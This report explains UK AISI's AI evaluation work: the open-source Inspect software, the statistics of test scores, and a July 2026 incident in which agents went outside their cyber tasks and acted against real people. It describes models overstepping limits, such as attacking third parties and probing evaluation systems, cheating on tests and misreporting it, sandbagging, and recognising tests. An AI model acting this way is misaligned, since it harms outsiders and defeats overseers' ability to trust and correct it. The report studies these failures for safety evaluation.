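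Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are not good predictors of what either model would do elsewhere. Some agents built on what earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent, and most of the actions came from one sustained effort.

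The agents had not broken out of the sandbox or attacked AISI's systems. AISI had guarded against those risks but not against harm to anyone else. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. The activity could continue for up to three days because nobody was monitoring the agents' actions in real time.

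AISI named several causes. The agents kept looking for a way to complete a very hard task, and nobody had told them not to involve real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task. That mistake was only part of the explanation, since agents did similar things in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI also blamed its own judgement, because it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

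AISI could not establish how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. If they thought their targets were imaginary, the incident does not show that they would deceive real people. But real people received the messages either way, so testers have to contain a model without relying on what it believes.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both consider Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is better training, and another is that the newer models recognised the test.

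### The pause and the new rules

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October, following two months of work with support from the NCSC. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes. Testers now have tighter control over what an agent can reach on the internet, and they have to justify giving it any access. New monitoring follows each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task. AISI also now designs tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and staff make additional checks that a model can complete each task in the intended way.

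The changes restrict internet access, so a model may do worse in a test than a real attacker would. AISI hopes to keep the tests realistic, but it will sometimes have to choose between measuring a model's full ability and keeping other people safe. Real-time monitoring helps, since testers can allow more access if they can stop an agent quickly. But the monitor has to recognise a harmful action among the many aggressive but legitimate ones that a cyber test requires, which is a new research problem.

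The accident in a government laboratory created demand for research within two months. It became the basis of new tests, and on 28 September AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October AISI released Transect, free software that helps evaluators follow what an agent did during a long run.

Other testers had similar problems. In August The Next Web (2026) reported that mistakes by Irregular, a private testing company, had let models reach the internet during evaluations. A researcher at the security firm SentinelOne warned that there might be victims nobody knew about. But METR (2026) announced at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

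AISI also intended to have METR review the July incident independently. When AISI published its account on 4 August, the two were still deciding what the review would cover, and METR does not appear to have published the review by early December. So far, the public explanation of what went wrong comes mainly from AISI, which ran the test.

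## What is Inspect, and why did other evaluators adopt it?

Inspect is AISI's free software for writing, running and scoring evaluations of AI models. AISI built it for its own tests and released it on 10 May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) called this the first time a state-backed body had led the development of such a platform and released it for wider use. By 2026, several other evaluators were running their tests on it, including two that had already written similar software.

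### Why testers need shared software

Even a simple agent test needs code that sends prompts to the model, passes its commands to an isolated computer, returns the output, checks the final answer and saves a record. According to AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, teams often rewrite this code for each new set of tests, which leaves less time for designing the tests.

Results are also hard to compare when evaluators use different software. Two teams can give the same model the same challenge and get different scores because one allowed three attempts and the other allowed one. Exchanging tests is difficult too. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes converting its tests to the software its partners used as "quite painful".

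Inspect was largely the work of JJ Allaire, who founded the statistical software company RStudio. According to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025), Allaire developed it during a sabbatical at AISI. He wanted to make large evaluations reproducible and let people run almost any benchmark with a single command.

### How Inspect works

An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset, a solver and a scorer. AISI's *Inspect*, an early version of the documentation, explains them with a test of whether a model can follow what other people know and believe.

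The *dataset* is a table of samples, each with a prompt and the correct answer. In one sample, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the correct answer is "pantry".

The *solver* is the procedure that gets an answer from the model. It can just send the prompt and collect the reply. In this example, it asks the model to reason step by step, then to criticise and improve its answer. For harder tasks, the solver can be an agent that uses tools over many turns.

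The *scorer* compares the answer with the correct one. Matching text works for a hidden flag, but a model may answer the question about the sweater in a full sentence, so the scorer makes a second call to a language model to judge whether the meaning is right. The current edition of AISI's *Inspect* warns that the model under test marks its own answers unless the tester chooses another grader, and a careless tester could easily miss this.

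If the solver is an agent that runs code, Inspect also needs a sandbox. Inspect runs outside the sandbox, sends the model's commands into it and returns the results to the model. The tester can limit the number of messages, the time or the cost so that a stuck agent doesn't run indefinitely.

Inspect writes a log of each run, with the settings, every prompt and answer, the scores, any errors and the amount of text the model processed. A tester who sees a surprisingly low score can open the log and check whether the model failed to solve the problem or one of its tools crashed. Another team can also check the log to see how many attempts the model had, which they couldn't tell from the score alone.

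### A worked example

Suppose a tester has five capture-the-flag challenges and runs an agent on each four times. Models can respond differently to the same prompt, so a single run could be lucky or unlucky. In Inspect, each pass through the dataset is called an "epoch". The scorer gives 1 if the agent submits the correct flag and 0 if it doesn't.

| Challenge | Runs solved | Average score |
|---|---|---|
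| A | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| E | 0 of 4 | 0 |

By default, Inspect averages the runs for each challenge and then averages the five results, which gives 45%. AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists other ways to combine the runs. The agent solved three of the five challenges at least once, which would give 60%, but only one every time, which would give 20%. The 60% figure is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying, and the 20% figure for a company that wants to rely on the agent for routine security work.

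Inspect also calculates the standard error, a measure of how far the score might move if the tester had drawn a different set of similar challenges. Here it is 20 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from below 0% to just above 100%, so this test gives almost no information about how the agent would do on such challenges in general. Running each challenge 40 times would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only five challenges. With 50 challenges and a similar spread of results, the standard error would fall to about 6 points.

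Inspect can do this arithmetic for any dataset, but the tester still has to decide whether the challenges represent the risk.

### What grew up around it

The largest addition is Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests that AISI developed with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute. The collection launched with dozens of tests in November 2024 (Allaire, *Announcing Inspect Evals*) and now has more than 200, covering subjects from coding to general knowledge. Many are well-known benchmarks whose original code nobody maintains any more.

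Researchers also use these tests for purposes other than measuring models. Arcadia Impact reports that some run a familiar benchmark to check that they have connected a new model correctly before a testing exercise, or to make sense of an odd result. Others modify a test to study whether models recognise that they are being tested.

In August 2025 AISI released its sandboxing toolkit because the sandboxes it had tried were too restrictive for agents. Some ran Python code safely but cut the agent off from files or the internet. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three plug-ins. One uses Docker, which runs programs in lightweight containers and is the easiest to start with. Another uses Kubernetes, which manages many containers at once and can simulate more complex systems. The third uses Proxmox to give the agent a full virtual machine, which is harder to break out of and suits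 the riskiest tests.

At the time, AISI was mainly worried about agents damaging infrastructure by accident. It was also considering the possibility that an agent would attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox.

With the cyber extension, setting up a new cyber test takes only two configuration files, one for the evaluation and one for the computers it needs. Test writers can easily produce variants of a test, for example with different instructions or tools, and the extension encourages them to check that the task is solvable. AISI used the extension internally for several months before releasing it, for tests ranging from simple challenges to simulated company networks.

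On 18 June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the equipment an evaluation team needs besides Inspect. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides it into five layers.

| Layer | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Inspect itself, for writing and scoring tests |
| Isolate | Sandboxes matched to the risk of each test |
| Connect | A link to model providers that records calls and controls costs |
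| Run | The computers, data and computing power that researchers work with |
| Scale | Supercomputer-scale hosting for the largest models whose weights are public |

A team can take one component or copy the whole design. The Playbook links to AISI's code where it is public, but teams need their own computing power. It will probably help a new government institute more than a small university group, which may never need or be able to afford the last layer.

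### The alternatives in 2024

When AISI released Inspect, researchers already had several free evaluation tools. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had a popular "evaluation harness" for running standard benchmarks on many models in the same way. The harness worked well for comparing models on fixed questions, but it lacked a general system for agents that take many steps and run commands in a sandbox, which AISI needed for its cyber and autonomy tests.

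OpenAI had released its Evals software in March 2023. A contributor could add a simple test by supplying a file of prompts and ideal answers. But OpenAI designed the software mainly for its own models, and testers had to write extra code to connect other companies' models. An independent evaluator might also hesitate to depend on software controlled by a company whose models it tests.

Vivaria, which METR developed in 2023, was the closest alternative. It ran agents on tasks, stored the results in a database and let researchers comment on individual steps. In August 2024, Inspect was not clearly better. METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024) found that both tools could run agents, display the agents' actions and let a human attempt the same task with the agent's tools. Vivaria had a built-in way for a person to choose the agent's next action, while Inspect users had to write code for that.

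Vivaria was less suitable than Inspect for other people to build software on. METR's *Vivaria* warns that several of its main interfaces have no version numbers and can change at any time. A team working alongside the developers can tolerate this, but an outside group's tests could stop working without warning.

### Who adopted it, and on what evidence

Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, called its tools the world's most widely used government-backed evaluation tools in *Our 2025 year in review*. Few governments have released any, so this could be true even if few people used them. AISI also has an interest in reporting that its software is popular, so the adopters' own accounts are better evidence.

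Apollo announced its switch to Inspect on 13 November 2024, after a three-month trial. It had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own lightweight framework. Apollo was sceptical at first because it expected that converting its tests would take weeks and introduce new bugs, and that it would have less control over the design. It also preferred its own framework's stricter checks on the types of data that pass through a program, which catch some mistakes before a test runs.

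Apollo changed its mind partly because it expected Inspect to gain features, such as secure sandboxes, that Apollo would have needed months to build. It was also swayed by Inspect's developers, who often answered complex questions within hours and had some requested features ready the next morning. A larger company might not have given a small non-profit that much attention.

METR's move provides more technical evidence, because METR measured the effect of changing software. METR estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. In January 2026 METR (2026) published a comparison of five models on the same tasks in Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, while o3's was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. Both models had significantly higher task scores in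 Vivaria, probably because its prompts and scaffolding suited them slightly better.

The other three models showed no significant difference in task scores. When METR ran three models on its newer set of tasks, the two tools gave almost the same time horizons. The choice of software therefore affects these estimates, but by much less than their existing uncertainty.

METR now recommends Inspect for new projects and is winding down development of Vivaria. It still writes its own software, but builds it on top of Inspect. For example, METR's *Hawk* runs Inspect evaluations on cloud computers, sets up the isolated environments, manages access to models and collects the results in a database.

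The evidence of government adoption is clearest for CAISI. AISI says it helped CAISI adopt the sandboxing tools. An AISI researcher quoted by Arcadia Impact said that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a set of cyber challenges, on the one in Inspect Evals. Two CAISI staff also sent Arcadia detailed feedback about Inspect Evals in September 2025. Their complaints are better evidence of use than a testimonial, since people rarely report detailed problems with software they don't use. AISI says other government institutions have adopted Inspect, but doesn't name them.

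AI developers also use Inspect, although most of the evidence comes from its creator, Allaire. According to Husain, Allaire said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the company behind Grok had adopted it. The evidence is firmer for Anthropic, whose Petri tool is based on Inspect. Petri uses AI agents to look for problems such as deception in other models, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic used it to evaluate Claude models.

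Inspect's download figures are large but hard to interpret. pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* page listed 115.5 million downloads in total and 3.7 million in the latest 30 days. These include automated downloads, which can occur whenever a company's servers reinstall their software. The site's breakdown by version adds up to about 24 million downloads for the latest quarter. If that quarter ends with the same 30 days, downloads averaged around 10 million a month in the previous two months and then fell by nearly two-thirds. The number of people using Inspect is unlikely to have fallen that fast, so a few automated systems probably account for much of the total.

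The number of contributors is a better sign of commitment. AISI counts more than 240 for the core software alone, though that total doesn't separate people who fixed one typo from people who wrote major features. AISI also gets useful engineering from outside developers without hiring them. One especially active developer, who had a grant through the charitable funding platform Manifund, spent seven months on the project and contributed 56 accepted changes to Inspect and related software.

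Apollo and METR could already run evaluations before they switched to Inspect, but it saved them work and made collaboration easier. It probably made a bigger difference to newcomers with no software of their own. How much of this benefit another tool would have provided depends on what would have been built without AISI.

### Should everyone use the same tool?

A shared tool lets evaluators exchange tests without converting them, and everyone benefits when somebody fixes a fault. Inspect is also open source, so anyone can read the code that runs a test. Allaire (2024) argues in *Case Study* that this openness supports trust because outsiders can examine the methods and results themselves. They can do so only in part, because AISI keeps many of its most sensitive tasks secret and a reader can't judge a test by the software alone.

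The main danger is that evaluators will all make the same mistakes. If a standard scorer has a fault, several institutes can publish matching wrong results, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. METR could detect the effect of its software because it still had two systems to compare. As evaluators retire their own frameworks, fewer will be able to make that comparison.

Ready-made tests can spread errors in the same way. In 2025, users told Arcadia Impact that they didn't fully trust the tests in Inspect Evals and ran their own checks, which duplicated work the collection was meant to save them. Some tests crashed, while others failed silently, for example by giving a model credit for exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Changes to outside software that the tests relied on could also alter how the tests behaved without anyone noticing.

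Scores from before and after a fix to a test may not be comparable, so the maintainers of Inspect Evals give a test a new version number when a change could affect its scores. AISI's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* suggests running older models again on the new version, which can be expensive for agent tests and is sometimes impossible. When METR updated its tasks and software, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

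Inspect changes quickly. It went from version 0.3.225 on 23 May 2026 to 0.3.286 on 28 October, or about one version number every two or three days. The October release included a change to how Inspect reads files from a sandbox that could break existing tests. Unlike Vivaria users, a team using Inspect can stay on a numbered version until it is ready to upgrade, but it misses later fixes in the meantime.

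### Who keeps it running

AISI develops the core software with Meridian Labs, a non-profit that Allaire founded. Meridian also produces several of the main extensions, including one for analysing agent transcripts. Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian so that people across the industry would see its results as independent of any AI company. The same reasoning applies to Inspect, because a developer may be reluctant to rely on a competitor's software, and a foreign government may be reluctant to rely on software that only the British state controls.

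A separate team has always maintained Inspect Evals, and its funding has been less secure. AISI began paying Arcadia for this work in January 2025. Later that year Arcadia asked for funding for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5, but AISI's next contract paid for only 1.2, at £53,000 for three months. A full year at that rate would cost about 0.3% of AISI's reported £66 million budget.

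Arcadia expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to promptly answer users of the test collection, which AISI and CAISI were relying on. It appealed for $50,000 to fill the gap, and individual grant-makers at Manifund provided the money. One of them, Apollo co-founder Marius Hobbhahn, argued that a large funder should be supporting the project with hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

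By November 2026 another London non-profit, Generality Labs, had taken over the project. AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) states that it now accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Others can report faults or add tests they host themselves to a public register. This should reduce the work of reviewing contributions, but it also makes the collection less of a community project than it was at launch.

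Inspect is open source, so anyone could copy it and continue developing it if AISI lost interest. But the licence doesn't guarantee funding for that work, and Apollo adopted Inspect partly because it was confident that the existing team would maintain the software for at least a few years.

Inspect also has newer competitors. NVIDIA's evaluation software, like Inspect, can use one model to judge another's answers. Some widely used coding tests, such as Terminal-Bench 2.0, come in a format called Harbor. Meridian has written an adapter that lets Inspect run them, so evaluators can use tests from outside the Inspect community without giving up their existing tools.

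## Which problems of method did government testing expose?

Two laboratories' scores can both misrepresent a model's abilities, even when shared software makes the scores comparable. The testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, or they may have used too few tasks, or tasks that have little to do with real harm. A score also doesn't show what happened during a run, and a model may behave differently because it recognises the test. Researchers outside government had raised most of these problems before the institutes did. AISI mainly contributed free tools and evidence from models that few other outsiders could examine.

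### What a failed test leaves open

When a model fails to break into a simulated network, the tester knows only that it failed with the tools, instructions and time it was given. Somebody else might succeed with a better prompt, or by trying again. AISI therefore puts more specialised work into elicitation when it is worried about a motivated attacker with plenty of resources.

The effect of trying again is easy to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

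pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

For a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

AISI ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, so a model that never completed the range might still have done so with more attempts. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing all ten, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts with it will almost certainly succeed at least once. Ten straight failures are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as 26% per attempt.

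Testers don't know *p*. They have *n* runs, of which *c* succeeded, and using *c*/*n* for *p* in the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. The standard correction is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success. With two successes in ten runs, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%, while the simple formula gives 67%.

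The calculation has to be done separately for each task. In the earlier example of five capture-the-flag challenges, the agent's average score was 45%. The formula applied to that average predicts that the agent would solve 91% of the challenges in four attempts. It solved only 60%, because it failed two of the five every time. Repeated attempts help on tasks the model sometimes solves, but they may not help on tasks that require a skill it lacks.

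A larger budget can also allow longer attempts. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (words or parts of words) an agent can process in a run, and a run that hits the cap counts as a failure even if the agent was making progress. In early 2026 AISI and the testing company Irregular found that larger token budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks. A later AISI study found that the cap also affects how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. This could happen if newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones, since a low cap would then lower the newer models' scores most.

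AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that better scaffolding, the tools and software built around a model, consistently raised cyber scores, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. This makes models harder to compare, because a higher score may only reflect better tuning if testers tune the set-up for each model, while a single set-up may suit some models more than others. AISI described the right amount of tuning as an open question in 2024, and in July 2025 it published a protocol for running elicitation as a structured experiment. The first joint guidance from an international network of institutes also covers elicitation, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

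Capability tests assume that the model is performing as well as it can. A model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, could fail 1,000 attempts as easily as ten. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the Trends Report found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously. In late 2025 AISI also compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging in an "auditing game", in which one team prepares models that may be underperforming on purpose and another team tries to identify them.

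Researchers outside the institutes discovered the elicitation problem. OpenAI researchers popularised pass@k in 2021 as a way to score models that write code, and METR published guidelines on elicitation in March 2024. AISI's studies of token budgets are more of a contribution, because they showed how much an apparently minor setting could change a government's view of cyber risk.

### How much of a score is luck?

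Even with perfect elicitation, a score depends on which tasks the tester happened to choose. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, the standard error is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks, and model B solves 70 of another 100. The standard errors are 4.9 and 4.6 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 6.7 points. B's 10-point lead is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally capable models would produce a gap at least this large in about one comparison in seven. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from A being 3 points better to B being 23 points better. For a 10-point gap to be statistically significant by the usual standard, the tester would need about 175 tasks for each model.

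This arithmetic assumes that the tasks are independent, which they often are not. If the 100 tasks come in 20 groups of five, and the tasks in each group rely on the same kind of software flaw, a model that understands that flaw will probably solve all five. With a correlation of 0.5 within groups, the variance is three times as large, so the 100 tasks carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. The standard error of the difference rises from 6.7 to 11.6 points, which makes B's lead less than one standard error.

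Giving both models the same tasks can reduce the error. Suppose that A and B attempt the same 100 independent tasks, with these results:

| | B solved | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| **A solved** | 55 | 5 |
| **A failed** | 15 | 25 |

The scores are still 60% and 70%, but the models had the same result on 80 tasks, so only the other 20 help show which is better. B alone succeeded on 15 of those, and A alone on five. The standard error of the difference is √(15 + 5 − (15 − 5)<sup>2</sup>/100) / 100, or 4.4 points, and B's lead is now 2.3 standard errors. Pairing reduces the standard error here because both models tend to fail the same tasks. If their successes were unrelated, it would go back to about 6.7 points.

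The simple formula fails when a model solves everything or nothing, because it then gives a standard error of zero. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 completed runs on Zero Energy are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. All 12 runs used the same simulated network, so they don't show how the model's results would vary between networks.

Evaluations often have several layers, with repeated runs of each task, tasks within a subject, and subjects within an overall test. In May 2025 AISI released HiBayES, a framework that analyses such data with hierarchical models. A hierarchical model estimates every layer at once and uses the results for similar tasks to improve each estimate. Suppose an AI model solves 60% of tasks overall but all three in one subject. Its score of 100% for that subject is probably too high. If the hierarchical model gives the overall average the same weight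 as ten tasks, its estimate for the subject is (6 + 3) / 13, or 69%. A subject with 54 successes in 60 tasks would get an estimate of 86%, close to its raw score of 90%, because it has many more tasks.

The hierarchical model helps most when subjects have few tasks, as they often do in tests that experts have to write by hand. But it also assumes that the subjects are similar enough for results in one to help estimate scores in another. If one subject is unusual, the model will pull its score towards an average that doesn't apply. For a dangerous ability in a narrow field, that could hide the result the testers were looking for, so they should report the raw score as well.

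Two other AISI tools deal with related problems. A framework from mid-2025 estimates how reliable a language model is as a grader while also analysing the test results. This matters because running more tasks does not remove a grader's consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers. The second tool, optstop, from 2026, continues an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough, which saves computing power for the tasks that need it. The stopping rule has to depend on precision, because stopping when the result looks right biases it.

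Education researchers and doctors had long used these basic statistical methods to study pupils grouped in schools and patients treated at the same hospital. Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, applied the corrections for grouping and pairing to language models in November 2024, six months before AISI released HiBayES. AISI adapted established statistics to agent tests and put them into free software, and NIST later gave its own advice on reporting uncertainty.

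### From task success to real harm

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Before concluding that a high score means more danger, an evaluator needs evidence that the tasks require skills an attacker would use, that the model can pass those skills on to people who lack them or do the work itself, and that a lack of skill was holding the attacker back.

Human expertise gives evaluators a useful reference point for test tasks. In the Trends Report, AISI compared models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures in bacteriology, virology and chemistry. It graded cyber tasks by the experience they typically require, from under a year for an apprentice to more than ten years for an expert. Models first completed expert-level cyber tasks in 2025.

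That doesn't make a model equivalent to someone with ten years' experience, because the expert can also combine many tasks into one operation and recover when something goes wrong. techUK noted that, in the same report, models still struggled with realistic cyber challenges that required success at several stages. Failures compound over many steps, which helps explain the gap. A model that completes each step with 90% reliability would finish a 32-step attack, like the one on The Last Ones, only 3% of the time, while one with 98% reliability would finish it 52% of the time. Real agents can retry a step, so the figures are only illustrative, but they show how a small improvement on separate tasks can produce a sudden jump in completed attacks. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones four months after the report came out.

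Evaluations also need good coverage, because AISI found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity. A low score in one area is therefore weak evidence that the model would be little help in another. AISI also had to choose between narrow tasks, which are quicker to run and score, and more realistic open-ended ones. It was still undecided in 2024, but the cyber ranges it built later are a clear move towards realism.

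Human trials test whether a model makes a difference to the people using it. AISI planned to use a few such trials to find out what level of ability should cause concern, then compare later models against that level with cheaper automated tests. It warned against drawing strong conclusions from the automated tests alone.

The plan's weakness is that its calibration can go out of date. A trial in which novices ask a chatbot for advice may be of little use for judging an agent that does the work itself, and people also get better at using AI. Trials also have to use harmless substitute tasks.

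Testers can measure some effects directly. AISI ran large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, which *Science* published in December 2025, and studied whether chatbots inform or mislead voters. In persuasion research, testers can measure the outcome itself, which is a change in a participant's opinion. Biological weapons could do the most harm, but no ethical experiment can measure that harm directly, so the evidence has to be indirect.

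Whether a lack of skill is the main obstacle depends on the attacker. Someone who cannot obtain the materials for a weapon may gain little from better instructions. AISI can use secret information to judge this, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning, so they have to trust that it has matched its test tasks to the right dangers.

Psychologists have argued since at least the 1950s about whether tests measure what they are supposed to, and OpenAI published a 100-participant trial of AI help with biological threats in January 2024. The institutes took up the question of test validity early. Their most distinctive contribution is their access to secret information, which is also the hardest to assess from outside.

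### Reading what happened in a run

An agent test produces a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. Reading it can reveal that a tool crashed, that the task had no solution, or that the model succeeded by taking a shortcut.

An agent's score can depend on how testers count refusals. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures and 50% if testers exclude them. The 30% figure describes this version of the model with its refusals intact. The 50% figure is closer to what the model might do for someone who found a way past the refusals, but it could be too high if the model refused mostly the hardest tasks.

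Nobody can read every transcript of a large evaluation, so testers have a language model search for problems and people check what it finds. AISI described this approach in October 2025 and set out a step-by-step method in early 2026 using Inspect Scout, its free software for analysing transcripts.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined cheating in cyber tests in July 2026. It defined cheating as any action that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope to take a shortcut. An automated monitor flagged suspicious steps in each model's reasoning and actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used examples staff had found by hand to estimate how many cases it missed.

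Every model in the analysis cheated at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked computers that were not the target or probed the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which AISI took as a sign that a developer's training methods strongly influence cheating. Because the monitor can miss cases, the cheating rates are minimum estimates.

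In the most serious case, AISI set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI acknowledged that the model might have got into a less secure system. It published this account on 21 July 2026, four days before agents in another of its tests began acting against real people, so it already knew that combining a faulty task with internet access could be risky.

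AISI also tested two easier ways to detect cheating. One was to ask the model, but models did not consistently report what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. The other was to read the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). Models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and some models' reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating before they took it anyway. Testers therefore need to examine the models' actions.

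Monitors create work because people have to review their warnings, many of which can be false. If models cheat in 100 of 10,000 runs, and a monitor catches 90 of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest runs, it will produce 99 false alarms, more than half of its 189 warnings. AISI says it checks transcripts by hand for all its published capability results. It believes no undetected cheating has affected those results, but it would have the same impression if it had missed some.

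Searches can also miss problems when they leave out relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real systems during cyber evaluations. The scan found three incidents but missed a fourth because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these and found no further incidents as serious. In all four cases, a configuration mistake had connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet.

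AISI acknowledges that others documented cheating in evaluations before it did. Its study is useful because it compares models from several developers and measures how far testers can rely on a model's own account. Cheating is also slowing other evaluators down, since GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of it.

### When the model suspects a test

Transcripts can also reveal that a model recognises it is being tested. This is most damaging in alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, because good behaviour in a recognised test may not carry over to ordinary use. Capability tests are less affected, since a model can still show real ability by solving the task.

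*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported on AISI's tests of unreleased models and concluded that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

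If a model can recognise tests, its good behaviour in them can become weak evidence that it is trustworthy. Suppose an untrustworthy model misbehaves in 80% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does, while a trustworthy model always behaves well. If the untrustworthy model never recognises a test, it behaves well only 20% of the time, so good behaviour in one test is five times as likely from the trustworthy model. If the untrustworthy model recognises 96% of tests, it behaves well about 97% of the time, and a good result hardly helps to tell the two apart.

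The 96% figure is a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that the situation is real, or behave the same way regardless. The figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often this changed its behavior.

Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the judge connected awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. But the audit gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

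Testers need evidence of "evaluation invariance", meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. They can look for it by running the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs with the signs and 10% without them, the 2% figure understates the problem. If the rates match, high evaluation awareness is less of a concern. But a model as suspicious as Mythos 5.2 may still suspect a test after the testers have removed every sign they can think of. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its assessment, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

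This also makes it hard to settle the disagreement, reported by XenoSpectrum, over why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Better training and better recognition of tests would both reduce incidents in a test, but only better training would protect people outside the test.

Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The researchers recommend treating such actions as important evidence of a failure even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because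 a model that too readily decides its victims are imaginary is dangerous even if it is sincere.

Apollo Research reported in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised alignment evaluations, so AISI was not the first to raise this problem either. But AISI can test models from several companies before release, so it is well placed to show whether recognition is becoming more common across the industry.

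### Testing before release is no longer early enough

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, states that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee advanced models. A Chinese news summary, 新浪财经's *英国机构呼吁加强前沿AI安全管理* (2026), reports that evaluation methods were among them. Most evaluations had focused on whether a model was safe to release. AISI warned that models with more autonomy, particularly in cybersecurity, could now cause harm during training, internal company use, or the evaluation itself.

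A pre-deployment test cannot cover the first two stages if the tester receives the model only shortly before launch. By then, the model may have spent months running code in training environments and working on the company's own systems. Testing earlier brings back the elicitation problem, because a partly trained model may gain new abilities a few weeks after the test. AISI's July incident and the four incidents Anthropic found all happened at the third stage.

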